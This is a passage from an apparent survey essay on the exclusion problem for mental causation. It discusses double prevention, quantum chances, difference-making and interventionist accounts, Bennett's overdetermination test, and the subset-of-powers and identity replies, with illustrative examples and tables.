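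If this is right, the physical causes of Kate's movement are complete, in that they include everything that causes it, but they are not sufficient, because the desire was also required. The versions of closure that mention sufficient causes or fixed chances are then false, for the vase as well as for Kate's arm. The ban on non-physical causes may be true, but it doesn't rule out the dualist's theory, because the desire is not a cause. Gibb says that physicalists who want to rule the theory out would need the stronger principle that every physical event has only physical events in its causal history, including whatever enabled it as well as whatever caused it. She doubts that anyone could find evidence for this principle. A neuroscientist who traced the chain of neurons back from Kate's arm would find no gap in it, whether or not one desire had blocked another.

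That last point also works against her, since the same scientist would find no evidence for the enabling desire. And philosophers who think one event causes another when the second depends on the first can say that the button did cause the vase to break. Kim can't easily give this answer, because he insists that the problem of mental causation concerns causes that produce their effects.

Another objection is that without Kate's stronger desire, her desire to keep still would have stopped the neuron's effect, and apparently it could have done so only by acting on something physical. Gibb replies that this situation never arises, because an earlier neural event causes both the neuron's firing and the stronger desire. Kim Davies objects that this amounts to a pre-established harmony, much like Leibniz's. The earlier event also seems to guarantee that Kate's arm will go up, since it produces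 both the firing and the desire that protects it. The movement would then have a sufficient physical cause after all, although not an immediate one.

Buckareff and Hawkins, in *Emergent Mental Properties are Not Just Double-Preventers*, defend Gibb's theory against the charge of harmony but think that another of Davies's objections succeeds, namely that sometimes there is nothing to prevent. If Sid has no wish to stay at the bottom of the hill, his desire for the view has no rival to block, so the theory gives it no role in his climb. They propose giving mental properties a larger part in structuring causal processes than double prevention allows.

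### Quantum chances

On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events have no sufficient cause of any kind. For example, nothing that happened earlier determines whether a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour. This might seem to leave room for the mind to determine the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Henry Stapp as arguing from contemporary physics that the physical world has causal gaps and that the mental fills them.

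Papineau answers that in quantum mechanics, physical causes fix the probability of an outcome even when they don't fix the outcome itself. If Sid's will influenced whether an atom decayed, it would presumably change that probability. Indeterminism therefore refutes the versions of closure on which every physical event has a sufficient cause, but not the version on which physical causes fix the chances of every physical event.

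The free will theorem, which the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published in 2006 and later strengthened, does not alter this. It concerns two distant experimenters who each choose the directions in which to measure the spin of one particle from an entangled pair. Conway and Kochen assume that some standard quantum predictions about the results are correct, and that neither experimenter's choice can influence what happens at the other's end. They prove that if the past does not determine the experimenters' choices, it does not determine the particles' responses either. "Free" here means only "not determined by the past". The theorem does not show that anyone's choices are free in this sense, so a determinist can accept it and still hold that the past determines them. Nor does it show that an intention influences a particle, since the measurement results still occur with the frequencies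 that quantum mechanics predicts.

A made-up example shows what it would take for an intention to change the chances. Suppose that, given the complete physical state of a neuron and its surroundings, physics gives the neuron a 0.5 chance of firing, and that Sid's intention raises this to 0.6. Over 100 independent trials:

```
Expected firings from physics alone:    100 × 0.5 = 50
Standard error:                         √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5
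Expected firings with the intention:    100 × 0.6 = 60
Expected excess:                        10, or two standard errors
```

One run of 100 trials would not be decisive. A neuron with a 0.5 chance of firing fires 60 times or more in about 3 per cent of such runs, and one with a 0.6 chance does so in slightly more than half. More trials would help, because the expected excess of firings grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the standard error grows only with the square root of that number. At a 0.6 chance, the expected excess after 400 trials is four standard errors. Even if the intention raised the chance only to 0.51, the expected excess would be two standard errors after 10,000 trials.

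In practice, nobody can calculate the physical chance that a neuron in a living brain will fire, because the calculation requires the complete physical state. Finding that the neuron fires more often when Sid has the intention would also prove nothing. Physicalists expect that too, because his intention has a physical realizer, which may raise the chance. The extra firing would count against closure only if the chance calculated from physics were still 0.5 with the realizer included.

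Suppose intentions settle each outcome without changing the overall frequency. For example, Sid intends to swing his leg on half of the 100 trials, and the neuron fires on exactly those trials. The total is 50, as physics predicts, but the neuron fires every time he intends to swing his leg and never when he doesn't. Either some physical difference between the two groups of trials explains this, in which case physical causes fixed the chances after all, or none does, and closure is false.

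If an intention distinct from everything physical alters the chances that physical causes would otherwise fix, closure is false, and a long enough series of trials could in principle reveal this. Tom Froese's irruption theory gives up closure in this way. If the intention leaves those chances unchanged, closure survives, and indeterminism alone does not explain how the intention matters, though Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell argue that indeterminism leaves room for the organization of the whole organism to matter. The intention's efficacy would then have to consist in something other than a departure from what physics predicts, perhaps in the fact that Sid would not have climbed the hill if he had wanted something else.

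## Intentions as difference-makers

If Sid had preferred a quiet afternoon to the view, he would have stayed at the bottom of the hill. This can be true even if physical causes fix the chances of every movement his legs make. Some defenders of non-reductive physicalism think causation requires only this kind of dependence. They say causes are difference-makers, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred without it. If they are right, Kim was wrong to assume that whatever is enough for an effect is a cause of it.

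Stephen Yablo gave the standard example in 1992. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks at it. The triangle's being scarlet was enough for the peck, because everything scarlet is red. But the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too, so it would be misleading to say that it pecked because the triangle was scarlet. Yablo concluded that a cause has to be proportional to its effect, which means that it includes what mattered to the effect and little else. Being red is proportional to the peck. Being scarlet is too specific, and being coloured is not specific enough, since the pigeon ignores blue triangles.

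The exclusion principle seems to imply the opposite. Being red supervenes on being scarlet, and being scarlet is enough for the peck, so being red should not count as a cause. If that conclusion is wrong about the pigeon, it may also be wrong about Sid, whose intention could be related to its neural realizer much as red is related to scarlet.

### Two conditions

Christian List and Peter Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn Yablo's idea into an exact test. A factor C makes a difference to an effect E if E would occur were C to occur, and would not occur were C not to occur:

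```
(1)   C  □→   E
(2)  ¬C  □→  ¬E
```

The symbol ¬ means "not", and A □→ B means that if A were the case, B would be the case. List and Menzies evaluate such conditionals using a method due to the philosopher David Lewis, which counts possible situations as closer to the actual one the more similar they are to it. A □→ B is true if B holds in all the closest situations where A holds. Lewis thought that no other situation could be as close to the actual one as it is to itself, so for him condition (1) is automatically true whenever C and E both occur. List and Menzies relax this by treating situations that differ from the actual one only in irrelevant details as equally close. Condition (1) then requires that E would still occur if those details varied.

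Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more and does nothing at lower doses. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. "Taking more than 50 mg" fails condition (1), because a dose of 100 mg would not have cured her. "Taking exactly 150 mg" fails condition (2), because she could have taken 200 mg and recovered. "Taking at least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

Let M be Sid's intention to climb, and suppose that three neural states, N1, N2 and N3, can realize it. On this occasion N1 realizes it, and the effect is the swing of his right leg. Suppose also that situations in which N2 or N3 realizes the intention are just as close to the actual one, and that those in which he has no such intention are further away. The table compares a case in which any of the three states would produce the swing with one in which only N1 would.

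| | Any realizer will do | Only N1 will do |
|---|---|---|
| Leg swings with N1 (the actual situation) | Yes | Yes |
| Leg swings with N2 | Yes | No |
| Leg swings with N3 | Yes | No |
| Leg swings without the intention | No | No |
| Does the intention make a difference? | Yes | No, it fails condition (1) |
| Does N1 make a difference? | No, it fails condition (2) | Yes |

In the first case, the leg would have swung even without N1, because N2 or N3 would have realized the same intention. In the second, the intention is not specific enough to guarantee the effect, just as a target's being red does not guarantee that a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet will peck at it.

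### Exclusion in both directions

The table illustrates two results that List and Menzies prove. They restate the exclusion principle in terms of difference-makers, so that if one property supervenes on a distinct property, the two never both make a difference to the same effect. The principle can hold through upward exclusion, where only the realizer makes a difference, as Kim would expect, or through downward exclusion, where only the mental property does.

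Downward exclusion occurs exactly when M makes a difference to E and, in at least one of the closest situations without N1, M is still present and E occurs. Suppose first that M makes a difference and that such a situation exists. Then N1 fails condition (2), because the leg might still have swung without it. Conversely, suppose M meets both conditions and N1 fails at least one. N1 meets condition (1), because the closest situations with N1 are among the closest situations with M, and the leg swings in all of those. So N1 fails condition (2), and the leg swings in some closest situation without N1. Sid must still have the intention there, because otherwise that situation would also be among the closest ones without M, and in those the leg stays still.

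Upward exclusion occurs when N1 makes a difference and M fails one of its own conditions. The second column of the table shows a case where M fails condition (1). M fails condition (2) if Sid's leg would have swung without the intention, perhaps because his dog would have pulled him up the path.

In a third case, the intention and N1 both make a difference. Suppose that only N1 moves the leg, but that situations with N2 or N3 are a little further from the actual one than the table assumed. Then the closest situations with the intention all have N1, so the intention passes condition (1). It passes condition (2) as before, and so does N1. The reworded principle is therefore false for some systems and true for others, which is surprising if exclusion is "virtually an analytic truth", as Kim held. But this case differs from the second column only in which situations count as close, not in what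 would happen under each realizer, and the theorem does not settle how to decide which situations are close.

List and Menzies think that we normally assume the pattern in the first column, because we expect causes to work under slightly different conditions. Lewis contrasted firing a large bullet at someone at point-blank range with writing a letter of recommendation. The shot would have killed the victim in almost any similar circumstances. The letter gets one candidate a job, so a rival moves to another city, marries there and has descendants, one of whom dies. That death would not have occurred without the letter, but hardly anyone would say that the letter caused it, because so many small changes would have prevented it. People's intentions seem more like the shot, since Sid would probably still have set off if a few of his neurons had fired a millisecond later.

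### Monkeys planning to reach

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, based a related account on how scientists test causal claims. According to his interventionism, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that overrides X's usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but forcing the needle down does not produce one, so the reading does not cause the storm.

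In 2008 Woodward applied this account to neural recordings that Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology had made from monkeys. The group had earlier found a way to separate a plan from the movement that carries it out. According to Caltech's *Scientists Find "Good Intentions" in the Brain*, the group taught monkeys to reach for a target if a signal light was green and only to look at it if the light was red, and to wait more than a second before doing either. Neural activity that differed between the two plans during the wait could not result from the movement, because the monkey had not yet moved.

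Woodward used a 2004 study by Sam Musallam, Andersen and colleagues that aimed to help develop prosthetic devices for paralysed people. The researchers recorded individual neurons in the parietal reach region, which is active when a monkey plans a reach. They used the recordings to train a computer program to infer which target a monkey intended to reach for. The program then moved a cursor to the target it inferred while the monkey kept still. List and Menzies report that, with eight targets, the program was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

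The program relied on firing rates, the number of spikes per second, and many different sequences of spikes give the same rate. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for fruit on its left, and one sequence realizes this intention. If its neurons had fired in a slightly different order at the same rate, the monkey would have had the same intention and made the same reach. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the exact sequence does not meet the second.

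The recordings make this plausible but don't establish it. The program's success with firing rates shows that they carry information about the monkey's goal, but the timing of the spikes might carry more. A success rate of 67.5 per cent also falls well short of the exceptionless connection that condition (1) requires, although noise and the small number of recorded neurons could explain the errors. Moreover, inferring a plan doesn't test what happens when the plan is changed. Experiments that change what people want or believe and then observe what they do provide better evidence that plans make a difference. Social psychologists have long carried out such experiments.

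### Changing an intention and nothing else

A friend tells Sid that fog has covered the summit, and he decides not to climb. She has changed both his intention and his brain, because the intention supervenes on the brain. Beginning in 2009, Michael Baumgartner used this fact to argue that interventionism supports Kim. Non-reductive physicalists agree that Sid's neural state affects his legs. The friend's remark therefore affects his legs through that neural state as well as through his intention, so it is not an intervention on the intention in Woodward's sense. The same is true of every other way of changing the intention. If no intervention on an intention is possible, Woodward's theory implies that intentions cause nothing.

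Experimenters hold fixed any other factor that might affect the result. In the barometer case, someone can move the needle while the air pressure stays the same. But if Sid's neural state includes everything his intention supervenes on, the intention cannot change while that state is held fixed.

Woodward replied in 2015 by amending the definition so that an intervention on X may also change whatever X supervenes on, as long as it does not affect Y by another route. A test of X has to hold fixed only the factors that could have varied independently of X. He defends this with an example from medicine. If total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, nobody can raise the total while holding both kinds fixed. It would be strange to conclude from this that total cholesterol has no effect on the heart.

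The amendment fits the purpose of experimental controls, which is to rule out rival explanations such as the air pressure behind the falling needle. An intention's realizer is not a rival of that sort, since Sid has the intention by having the realizer. But the cholesterol example also shows that, on interventionism, intentions are clearly causes only where their realizers have much the same effects. LDL and HDL affect the heart differently, so there may be no single answer to how raising total cholesterol affects it. Likewise, if N1 moved Sid's leg and N2 did not, there would be no single answer to what would happen if he intended to climb.

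Baumgartner argued in 2018 that even if mental causation is possible, no experiment could provide evidence for it. Suppose that in one world Sid's intention and his neural state both move his leg, and that in another only the neural state does, though the intention still supervenes on it. Every possible experiment would have the same result in both worlds. Baumgartner is right about this, but how much it matters depends on what causation is. An interventionist will deny that the two worlds differ, because on that view being a cause consists in how the effect would respond to interventions. Anyone who thinks causation involves more than this will find that the amendment assumes what it needed to show.

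Alexander Gebharter has restated the objection using causal Bayesian networks, which combine a diagram of causal arrows with probabilities. If the link between a realizer and an intention works like an arrow in such a network, then once we know the realizer, knowing the intention doesn't help us predict the movement any better, and there is no need for an arrow from the intention to the movement. Reuben Stern and Benjamin Eva replied in 2023 that this argument relies on assumptions about networks and causal relevance that non-reductive physicalists have no reason to accept. The disagreement is again over whether to treat the realizer as a separate factor and control for it.

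### Does downward exclusion violate closure?

If downward exclusion is common, many bodily movements seem to lack a physical cause. In *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) press this objection with the example of an intention to move a hand, which is realized by a neural event, N47. If N47 had not occurred, a different event, N48, would have realized the same intention, and the hand would have moved anyway. So the intention caused the movement and N47 did not. But N47 was the obvious candidate for the physical cause that closure requires.

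They think a defender of downward exclusion has three options, all bad. The first is to accept that ordinary actions violate closure, which they regard as giving up physicalism. The second is to weaken closure so that it requires only that something physical be sufficient for each movement, whether or not it is a cause. The third is to say that the effects of intentions always depend on the exact realizer, so that the intention and N47 both make a difference. This implies that the hand would not have moved if a slightly different neural event had realized the intention. They object that this conflicts with the reason for believing in multiple realization, which is that different neural events can play the same role in ordinary life.

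Menzies had already argued in *The Exclusion Problem, the Determination Relation, and Contrastive Causation* that a non-reductive physicalist can challenge closure. *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism* (Menzies 2015) is his fullest defence of this view, and it distinguishes two principles. The first is that every physical effect has something physical that is sufficient for it, given the laws of nature. Menzies accepts this but denies that it makes the sufficient state a cause. The second, that every physical effect has a physical difference-maker, would make the intention redundant, but he thinks it is false.

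He illustrates the distinction with a light switch. Flipping the switch quickly is sufficient to turn on the light, but flipping it slowly would also work, so the speed makes no difference. The same distinction can hold in a brain that obeys deterministic laws, where each exact physical state leads to only one later state. Many of the states in which Sid intends to climb lead to his leg swinging, while the nearest states in which he does not intend to climb lead to it staying still. His intention therefore makes a difference to whether his leg swings, even though every particle moves as physics predicts.

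This answers the worry that physicists would have to mention souls. Papineau defended closure by pointing out that nobody had found special forces in nerves or cells. This physiological evidence supports the first principle, but it doesn't show that the exact pattern of spikes makes a difference to whether a hand moves. Bermúdez and Cahen reply that explaining an event requires citing something without which it would not have happened. If so, N47 does not explain the movement, and physics cannot explain everything physical. But N47 does make a difference to the details, since with N48 the muscle fibres would presumably have contracted in a slightly different order. Physics can therefore explain exactly how the hand moved, while the intention can explain why it moved at all.

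Menzies may have conceded more than he needed to. He considers the objection that the property of being in N1, N2 or N3 passes the test whenever the intention does, since Sid has one exactly when he has the other. He answers that a list of very different physical states need not amount to a physical property. That is reasonable for a list that includes humans, sharks and unknown creatures, but much less convincing for the monkeys, whose firing rates are neural properties that researchers measure. If a monkey's intention to reach left makes a difference, so does the corresponding firing rate. The reach then has a physical difference-maker, and even the stronger principle holds. Kim could then ask why the intention is not identical with the firing rate. To resist this, a non-reductive physicalist has to show that the same intention occurs without that rate in other animals or at other times.

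### Can a cause be too specific?

Downward exclusion depends on proportionality, and some critics accept mental causes but reject proportionality as a condition on causation. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy* that Woodward's definition is weaker than the one List and Menzies use. For Woodward, X causes Y if at least one possible intervention on X would change Y. The pigeon would not peck if the triangle were changed from scarlet to blue, so the triangle's being scarlet is a cause of the peck, as is its being red, even though changing it from scarlet to crimson would have made no difference.

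The same reasoning makes N1 a cause of Sid's climb. Any intervention that removes his intention must remove N1, N2 and N3 together, and then he stays where he is. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that whenever a higher-level event is a cause, its physical realizer is one too. They accept closure and reject the exclusion principle, because a single movement has both causes. They keep proportionality as a condition on good explanations. A list of the positions of all the molecules in a gas would explain its pressure poorly, because it would not help anyone who wanted to change the pressure, but this does not show that the molecules have no effect on it.

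The drug example supports their position. The patient swallowed exactly 150 mg and nothing else, and it seems wrong to deny that this dose cured her just because 200 mg would have cured her too. "At least 150 mg" is a better explanation because other patients can learn from it how much they need to take, but it does not refer to a second thing that she swallowed.

Strict proportionality could also exclude the intentions it was meant to protect. Suppose Sid would have gone up the hill for the exercise if he had not been interested in the view. Then his intention to see the view fails condition (2), because he would have climbed without it. Only something more general, such as having some reason to go up, meets the condition. Yet he went up for the view, and the causal theory of action requires that reason to be a cause. Menzies sets aside cases with a backup cause as too complex for his purposes,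 and Lewis had to add to his theory to deal with them. But people often have more than one reason for doing something, so an account of intentions must eventually deal with such cases.

The safer claim is that Sid's intention makes a difference to whether he climbs. The objection about closure applies to the further claim that N1 is not a cause, which a defense of mental causation does not need. But a difference-making theorist who drops that further claim has two causes and must explain why exclusion does not apply to them.

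### Dependence and production

Kim had a more basic objection, that dependence is the wrong kind of causation. Raatikainen documents how Kim's own account of causation changed. In 1993 Kim assumed that a cause is a condition sufficient for its effect under a causal law. By 2007 he was insisting that a cause must produce its effect through a continuous process, such as a flow of energy or a transfer of momentum. "We care about mental causation because we care about human agency," he wrote, and he thought that agency requires production. On this view, Sid's wanting must bring about his movement, and it is not enough that he would have stayed at home if he had wanted something else.

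A well-known flaw in the older account is that a sufficient condition may not be a cause. In an example from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, a man takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. It is a law-like truth that men who take these pills do not become pregnant, so taking them is sufficient for not becoming pregnant. But taking them is not a cause, because he would not have become pregnant anyway. Causes also do not have to be sufficient. Raatikainen's example is low doses of radiation. If 10,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts, about five extra cancer deaths will probably follow, although nearly everyone exposed is unharmed. He concludes that the phrase "sufficient cause" in the premises of the exclusion argument confuses being sufficient for an effect with causing it. The radiation example is also hard to fit with List and Menzies's condition (1),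 which requires the effect to occur in all the closest situations. They deliberately set chancy causes aside, so a full theory would need a condition about probabilities.

Menzies argues that appealing to production does not solve the problem of the pills. A continuous process runs from swallowing the pills, through digestion, to the man's not being pregnant at the end of the year, and energy flows at every stage. Similarly, when a chalky cue hits a billiard ball, it transfers both momentum and a dot of blue chalk. To explain why only the momentum affects the ball's path, we have to say that the ball would have rolled the same way without the chalk, which is a claim about difference-making. Kim could accept this and require a cause both to make a difference to the effect and to produce it. Sid's intention would then still not count as a cause unless it is identical with something physical.

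Even neurons have trouble meeting that stricter requirement. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out in 2000 that muscles contract by a kind of double prevention, like the button that removes a barrier in front of a vase. A nerve signal triggers the release of calcium inside a muscle fibre. The calcium moves a protein that was blocking the fibre's contracting parts, and the fibre contracts using energy already stored in it. Sid's motor neurons therefore do not supply the energy that lifts his leg. If production requires a cause to transfer energy to its effect, his neurons do not produce the movement, and Kim's physical cause fails the same test that was supposed to exclude the mental one. Kim could count removing an obstacle as production, but he would then need another reason for saying that intentions cannot produce anything.

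However, Karen Bennett, whom Raatikainen quotes, doubts that changing the theory of causation makes the exclusion problem disappear, since we can still ask how two distinct things both cause the same movement. Kim's comparison with the shadows of a moving car also needs an answer. A bright lamp can blot out one shadow without affecting the next, so the first does not cause the second and fails even the original interventionist test. We cannot run the same test on Sid's desire for the view, because removing the desire means changing the neural state that realizes it. His desire therefore counts as a cause only under the amended definition.

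### Determinism without closure

Whether closure is a claim about physics remains in dispute. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, argue that Kim conflated closure with physical determinism. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration, but it does not mark any of them as the cause. A causal model adds a direction, which they write as *a* := *f*/*m*, because we change a body's acceleration by changing the force on it and usually cannot do the reverse. On their view, determinism is a claim about the equations, while closure is a claim about causes and can only be stated with a causal model. Physical laws could therefore determine every movement Sid makes even if some causes in the best causal model of his behaviour were mental. This resembles Menzies's distinction between sufficient conditions and difference-makers.

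They also describe a system that is supposed to have such causes, in which a feedback mechanism adjusts the lower level until certain equations about the higher level hold. The higher-level causes are changes in which equations the mechanism enforces. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that someone could intervene on the choice of equations while holding fixed both the lower-level dynamics and the way the higher level depends on the lower. But if physical laws determine everything the system does, it must change physically to start enforcing a different equation, just as Sid's brain must change when he gives up the summit. Anyone who intervened on its goal would also intervene on whatever realizes the goal, so the model still needs Woodward's amendment or something like it.

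## Denying that mental and physical causes compete

Suppose that Sid's intention and its neural realizer both cause his leg to swing. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, argues that no theory of causation can explain on its own why the swing is not overdetermined. When two bullets from a firing squad each suffice to kill a prisoner, a good theory has to count both as causes of the death. The simplest dependence theory counts neither, because the prisoner would still have died if either bullet had been missing. Its defenders treat this as a fault and try to repair it. But a repaired theory allows an effect to have two causes whether or not they overdetermine it. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at how the two causes are related.

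Many non-reductive physicalists say that an intention and its realizer are too closely related to compete. Bennett agrees, but she thinks the view's defenders must explain why a close relation that falls short of identity would prevent competition.

### A test for overdetermination

Bennett had proposed a test in *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003). Two causes, C1 and C2, overdetermine an effect E only if both of these conditionals are true, and not just trivially true:

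```
(O1)  (C1 & ¬C2)  □→  E
(O2)  (C2 & ¬C1)  □→  E
```

The first means that if C1 had happened without C2, E would still have happened. The second swaps the two causes. A conditional is trivially, or vacuously, true if its first half describes something impossible. For example, "If Sid were a married bachelor, he would climb the hill" is true on Lewis's theory only because no possible situation could make it false.

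| Candidate causes | First without the second | Second without the first | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bullets, each fatal | The prisoner dies | The prisoner dies | Overdetermination |
| Two people pushing a car that neither could move alone | The car stays put | The car stays put | Joint causes |
| A bullet and the bang of the gun | The prisoner dies | The prisoner lives | Only the bullet is a cause |
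| Sid's shutting the gate and the gate's being shut by Sid | Impossible | Impossible | One event described twice |

The test states only a necessary condition, since real overdetermination also requires each cause to be sufficient for the effect. Martin Jones offered Bennett a counterexample to the claim that the condition is necessary. Billy and Suzy make up a firing squad, and Billy, who stands closer to the victim, does not want to be the only one who shoots the victim. He waits a split second to make sure that Suzy has fired, and if she hasn't, he fires into the air. Suzy does fire, so Billy fires at the victim, and both bullets strike at once. But if Billy had fired and Suzy had not, his shot would have gone into the air and the victim would have lived, so one of the test's conditionals is false. Bennett answers that the relevant event is Billy's firing *at the victim*, which would have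 killed the victim whatever Suzy did. Alternatively, we can apply the test to the two bullets in flight.

In Sid's case, C1 is his intention and C2 is its realizer, N1. If N1 had been absent but Sid had intended to climb, N2 might have realized his intention instead, and his leg would still have swung. Bennett is wary of supplying a substitute realizer in this way, but she doesn't need to settle the matter, because the test rules out overdetermination if either conditional fails.

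(O2) concerns what would happen if N1 occurred without the intention, and whether it is vacuous or false depends on how much N1 includes. If N1 is a large physical state that includes everything the intention supervenes on, it cannot occur without the intention, so (O2) is vacuous. If N1 is only a burst of firing in one small region, it can occur without the intention, since the same cells might fire in a dish. But cells in a dish would not move anyone's leg, so (O2) is false. Bennett's example is the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres philosophers traditionally use to stand for whatever realizes pain. The firing amounts to pain only in certain surroundings, and she thinks it needs those same surroundings to make someone snatch a hand from a hot stove.

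The test gives a different result for a dualist who accepts closure, because she thinks only a contingent law of nature connects N1 with the intention. For her, the closest situation where N1 occurs without the intention is one where this law fails once and nothing physical changes. By closure, Sid's leg still swings, so (O2) is true, and not trivially. The dualist therefore cannot use the test to explain why Sid's two causes are unlike the two bullets. Bennett concludes that only physicalists can reject the exclusion principle in this way. Dualists have to give up closure, accept overdetermination or become epiphenomenalists.

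Bennett's argument requires that the surroundings that make N1 an intention also be the ones that let it move a leg, and for intentions these may differ. If Davidson was right, a swampman version of Sid at the foot of the hill would have no thoughts about the view. But it would have N1, and a spinal cord and muscles just like Sid's, so its leg would swing. Bennett could reply that this is not the closest situation in which N1 occurs without the intention, since replacing Sid's entire past is a much larger change than cutting some connections in his brain. That reply is reasonable, but whether cutting those connections would also stop the leg is an empirical question about anatomy.

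A more serious complaint is that a property can pass the test without causing anything. Take the property of either having N1 or being made of cheese. N1 cannot occur without it, so (O2) is vacuous and the two do not overdetermine the swing of Sid's leg. But nobody would conclude that this property helps to move his leg. Bennett accepts that her test does not show that anything mental is a cause. It is meant to answer the exclusion argument, which was supposed to show that there is no room for mental causes. She compares this to showing that there are job openings without showing that anyone is qualified to fill them. She also concedes that no physicalist can give intentions an efficacy that is independent of the physical. Sid's intention could therefore still be a cause, but before we can call it efficacious as an intention, it must meet some further condition, such as making a difference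 to whether he climbs.

### Red, scarlet and shared powers

Red is a determinable, a general property that things can have in more specific ways. Those ways, such as scarlet and crimson, are its determinates. A scarlet triangle is red by being scarlet, whereas a bachelor is a man who also has a separate property, being unmarried. In the paper that introduced the choosy pigeon, Yablo proposed that mental properties are related to their realizers as red is to scarlet, so that N1 is one specific way of intending to climb. If the model is right, Sid's intention and N1 do not compete to cause his leg to move, just as the triangle's redness and scarletness do not compete to cause the pigeon to peck.

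The model fits colours better than it fits minds. Scarlet and crimson differ in ways that reds can differ, such as hue and brightness. Intentions can differ in firmness or in how detailed a plan they involve. But N1 and N2 might differ only in the timing of a few spikes and realize intentions that are alike in both respects. They would then be different neural states but not different ways of intending.

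Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson each developed an account that keeps the useful part of the comparison. A property gives its bearer causal powers, and the powers that come with being red are some of those that come with being scarlet. Both properties can make Yablo's pigeon peck, but only scarlet can make a bird peck if it has learned to ignore every other shade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the account treat pain similarly. They say that pain can produce winces and groans, and that the firing of C-fibres can produce these and also tip a sensitive scale or help nourish a hungry lion.

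An invented list for Sid might look like this:

| Power | Intention to climb | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To start him walking uphill when the path is clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To make him look for another path when the gate is locked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To make him answer "to the top" when a friend asks where he is going | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To trigger an electrode at site A in his brain | No | Yes | No |
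| To trigger an electrode at site B | No | No | Yes |
| To tip a very sensitive scale | No | Yes | Yes |

The intention has only three of N1's five powers, so the two are different properties. N2 also has those three, so it can realize the same intention. When Sid finds the gate locked and looks for another path, he exercises the second power on the list once, and that power belongs to both the intention and N1. Shoemaker compares this to a salvo of shots fired at Smith, only one of which hits him. The salvo killed Smith, and so did that one shot, but he did not die of two causes as the prisoner did.

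The account also suits people who share Kim's view that a cause must produce its effect. Bennett points out that Shoemaker can treat causation as a transfer of energy, because an event and one of its parts can together transfer a single quantity of energy.

Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, discusses higher-level features that depend materially on lower-level features existing at the same time, yet are to some extent causally autonomous. Wilson calls a feature weakly emergent if it has some but not all of the powers of the lower-level feature it depends on. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, grants that literally sharing powers would remove the competition between the two features. For example, if Inez García-Johnson wins a race, the winner belongs to both the García family and the Johnson family, but the race has only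 one winner.

Bennett's worry is about the word "literal". To rule out overdetermination, the very power that belongs to the intention must also belong to N1, so particular powers must be things we can count and track, like "pebbles in a bucket". It is not enough for the intention to have fewer powers than N1. A rock has fewer powers than a phone of the same size, since it cannot call a taxi, but throwing both at a window can still overdetermine the breaking. Exactly similar powers are not enough either, since Billy and Suzy could overdetermine the breaking by throwing indistinguishable rocks in indistinguishable ways. Wilson says that her talk of powers is only shorthand for what a feature contributes to bringing about effects. Bennett doubts that shorthand can let us count and track powers in this way, but she offers this as a challenge and does not claim that Wilson cannot meet it.

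A defender can avoid counting powers by saying that the intention and N1 share a single instance. On this view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Wilson's work from 2011, intending to climb and having N1 are different properties because they come with different powers, but Sid's intending to climb today is the same instance as his having N1 today. This secures the sharing but requires accepting that the particular intention is a particular physical state, which brings the account close to the identity theory.

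Someone who doubts that intentions do anything will also object to the first column of the table. Wilson's definition requires a weakly emergent feature to have at least one power, and Bennett observes that a sceptic can therefore deny that intentions are weakly emergent. The best answer is that intending to climb consists largely in being disposed to walk uphill and to look for a way round locked gates, so a state with none of those powers would not be an intention to climb.

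The last row of the table raises a different problem. Any neural realizer can tip a sensitive scale, so the intention's powers cannot simply be those that all its realizers share. In *Not So Weak Emergence*, Paolini Paoletti asks why only certain subsets of a lower-level feature's powers correspond to higher-level features, and criticizes four possible answers, including Wilson's. The first three powers on Sid's list plausibly belong together because they all help to get him to the top, but this answer uses his goal to pick out the powers that were supposed to explain what the goal does.

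If an answer can be found, the subset account clearly implies that Sid's intention is efficacious as an intention, although it has no powers that N1 lacks. The powers he exercises in climbing are the ones that make his state an intention to climb, and N1's power to trigger an electrode plays no part.

### Identity without demotion

The identity reply holds that Sid's intention is a neural process, so there is only one cause and no competition. Kim reached a version of this view through functional reduction. Andersen describes a common understanding of that reduction, in which talk of mental causes is a placeholder for the "real" causal story about the brain.

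An identity theorist can deny that an intention loses any causal power by being identical to a neural process. If water is H₂O, the fact that H₂O puts out fires does not make it false that water does. Identity is also symmetrical, so if the intention is nothing but the neural process, the neural process is nothing but the intention, and whatever one causes, the other causes. On this view, the neural process cannot exclude the intention as a rival cause, because there is only one cause.

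Davidson's critics used the slippers example to raise the harder question of whether the process moves Sid's leg *because* it is an intention. Cynthia and Graham MacDonald answer that one event can be an instance of two distinct properties. Sid's intending to climb and his having N1 are the same event, just as someone's stroll at noon may also be his exercise at noon. Like Davidson, they hold that the event causes things simply as the event it is. Moore and Campbell object that this makes far too many properties causally relevant. If the same event is also an instance of drawing oxygen from the blood, then drawing oxygen would be just as relevant to Sid's going uphill as his intention.

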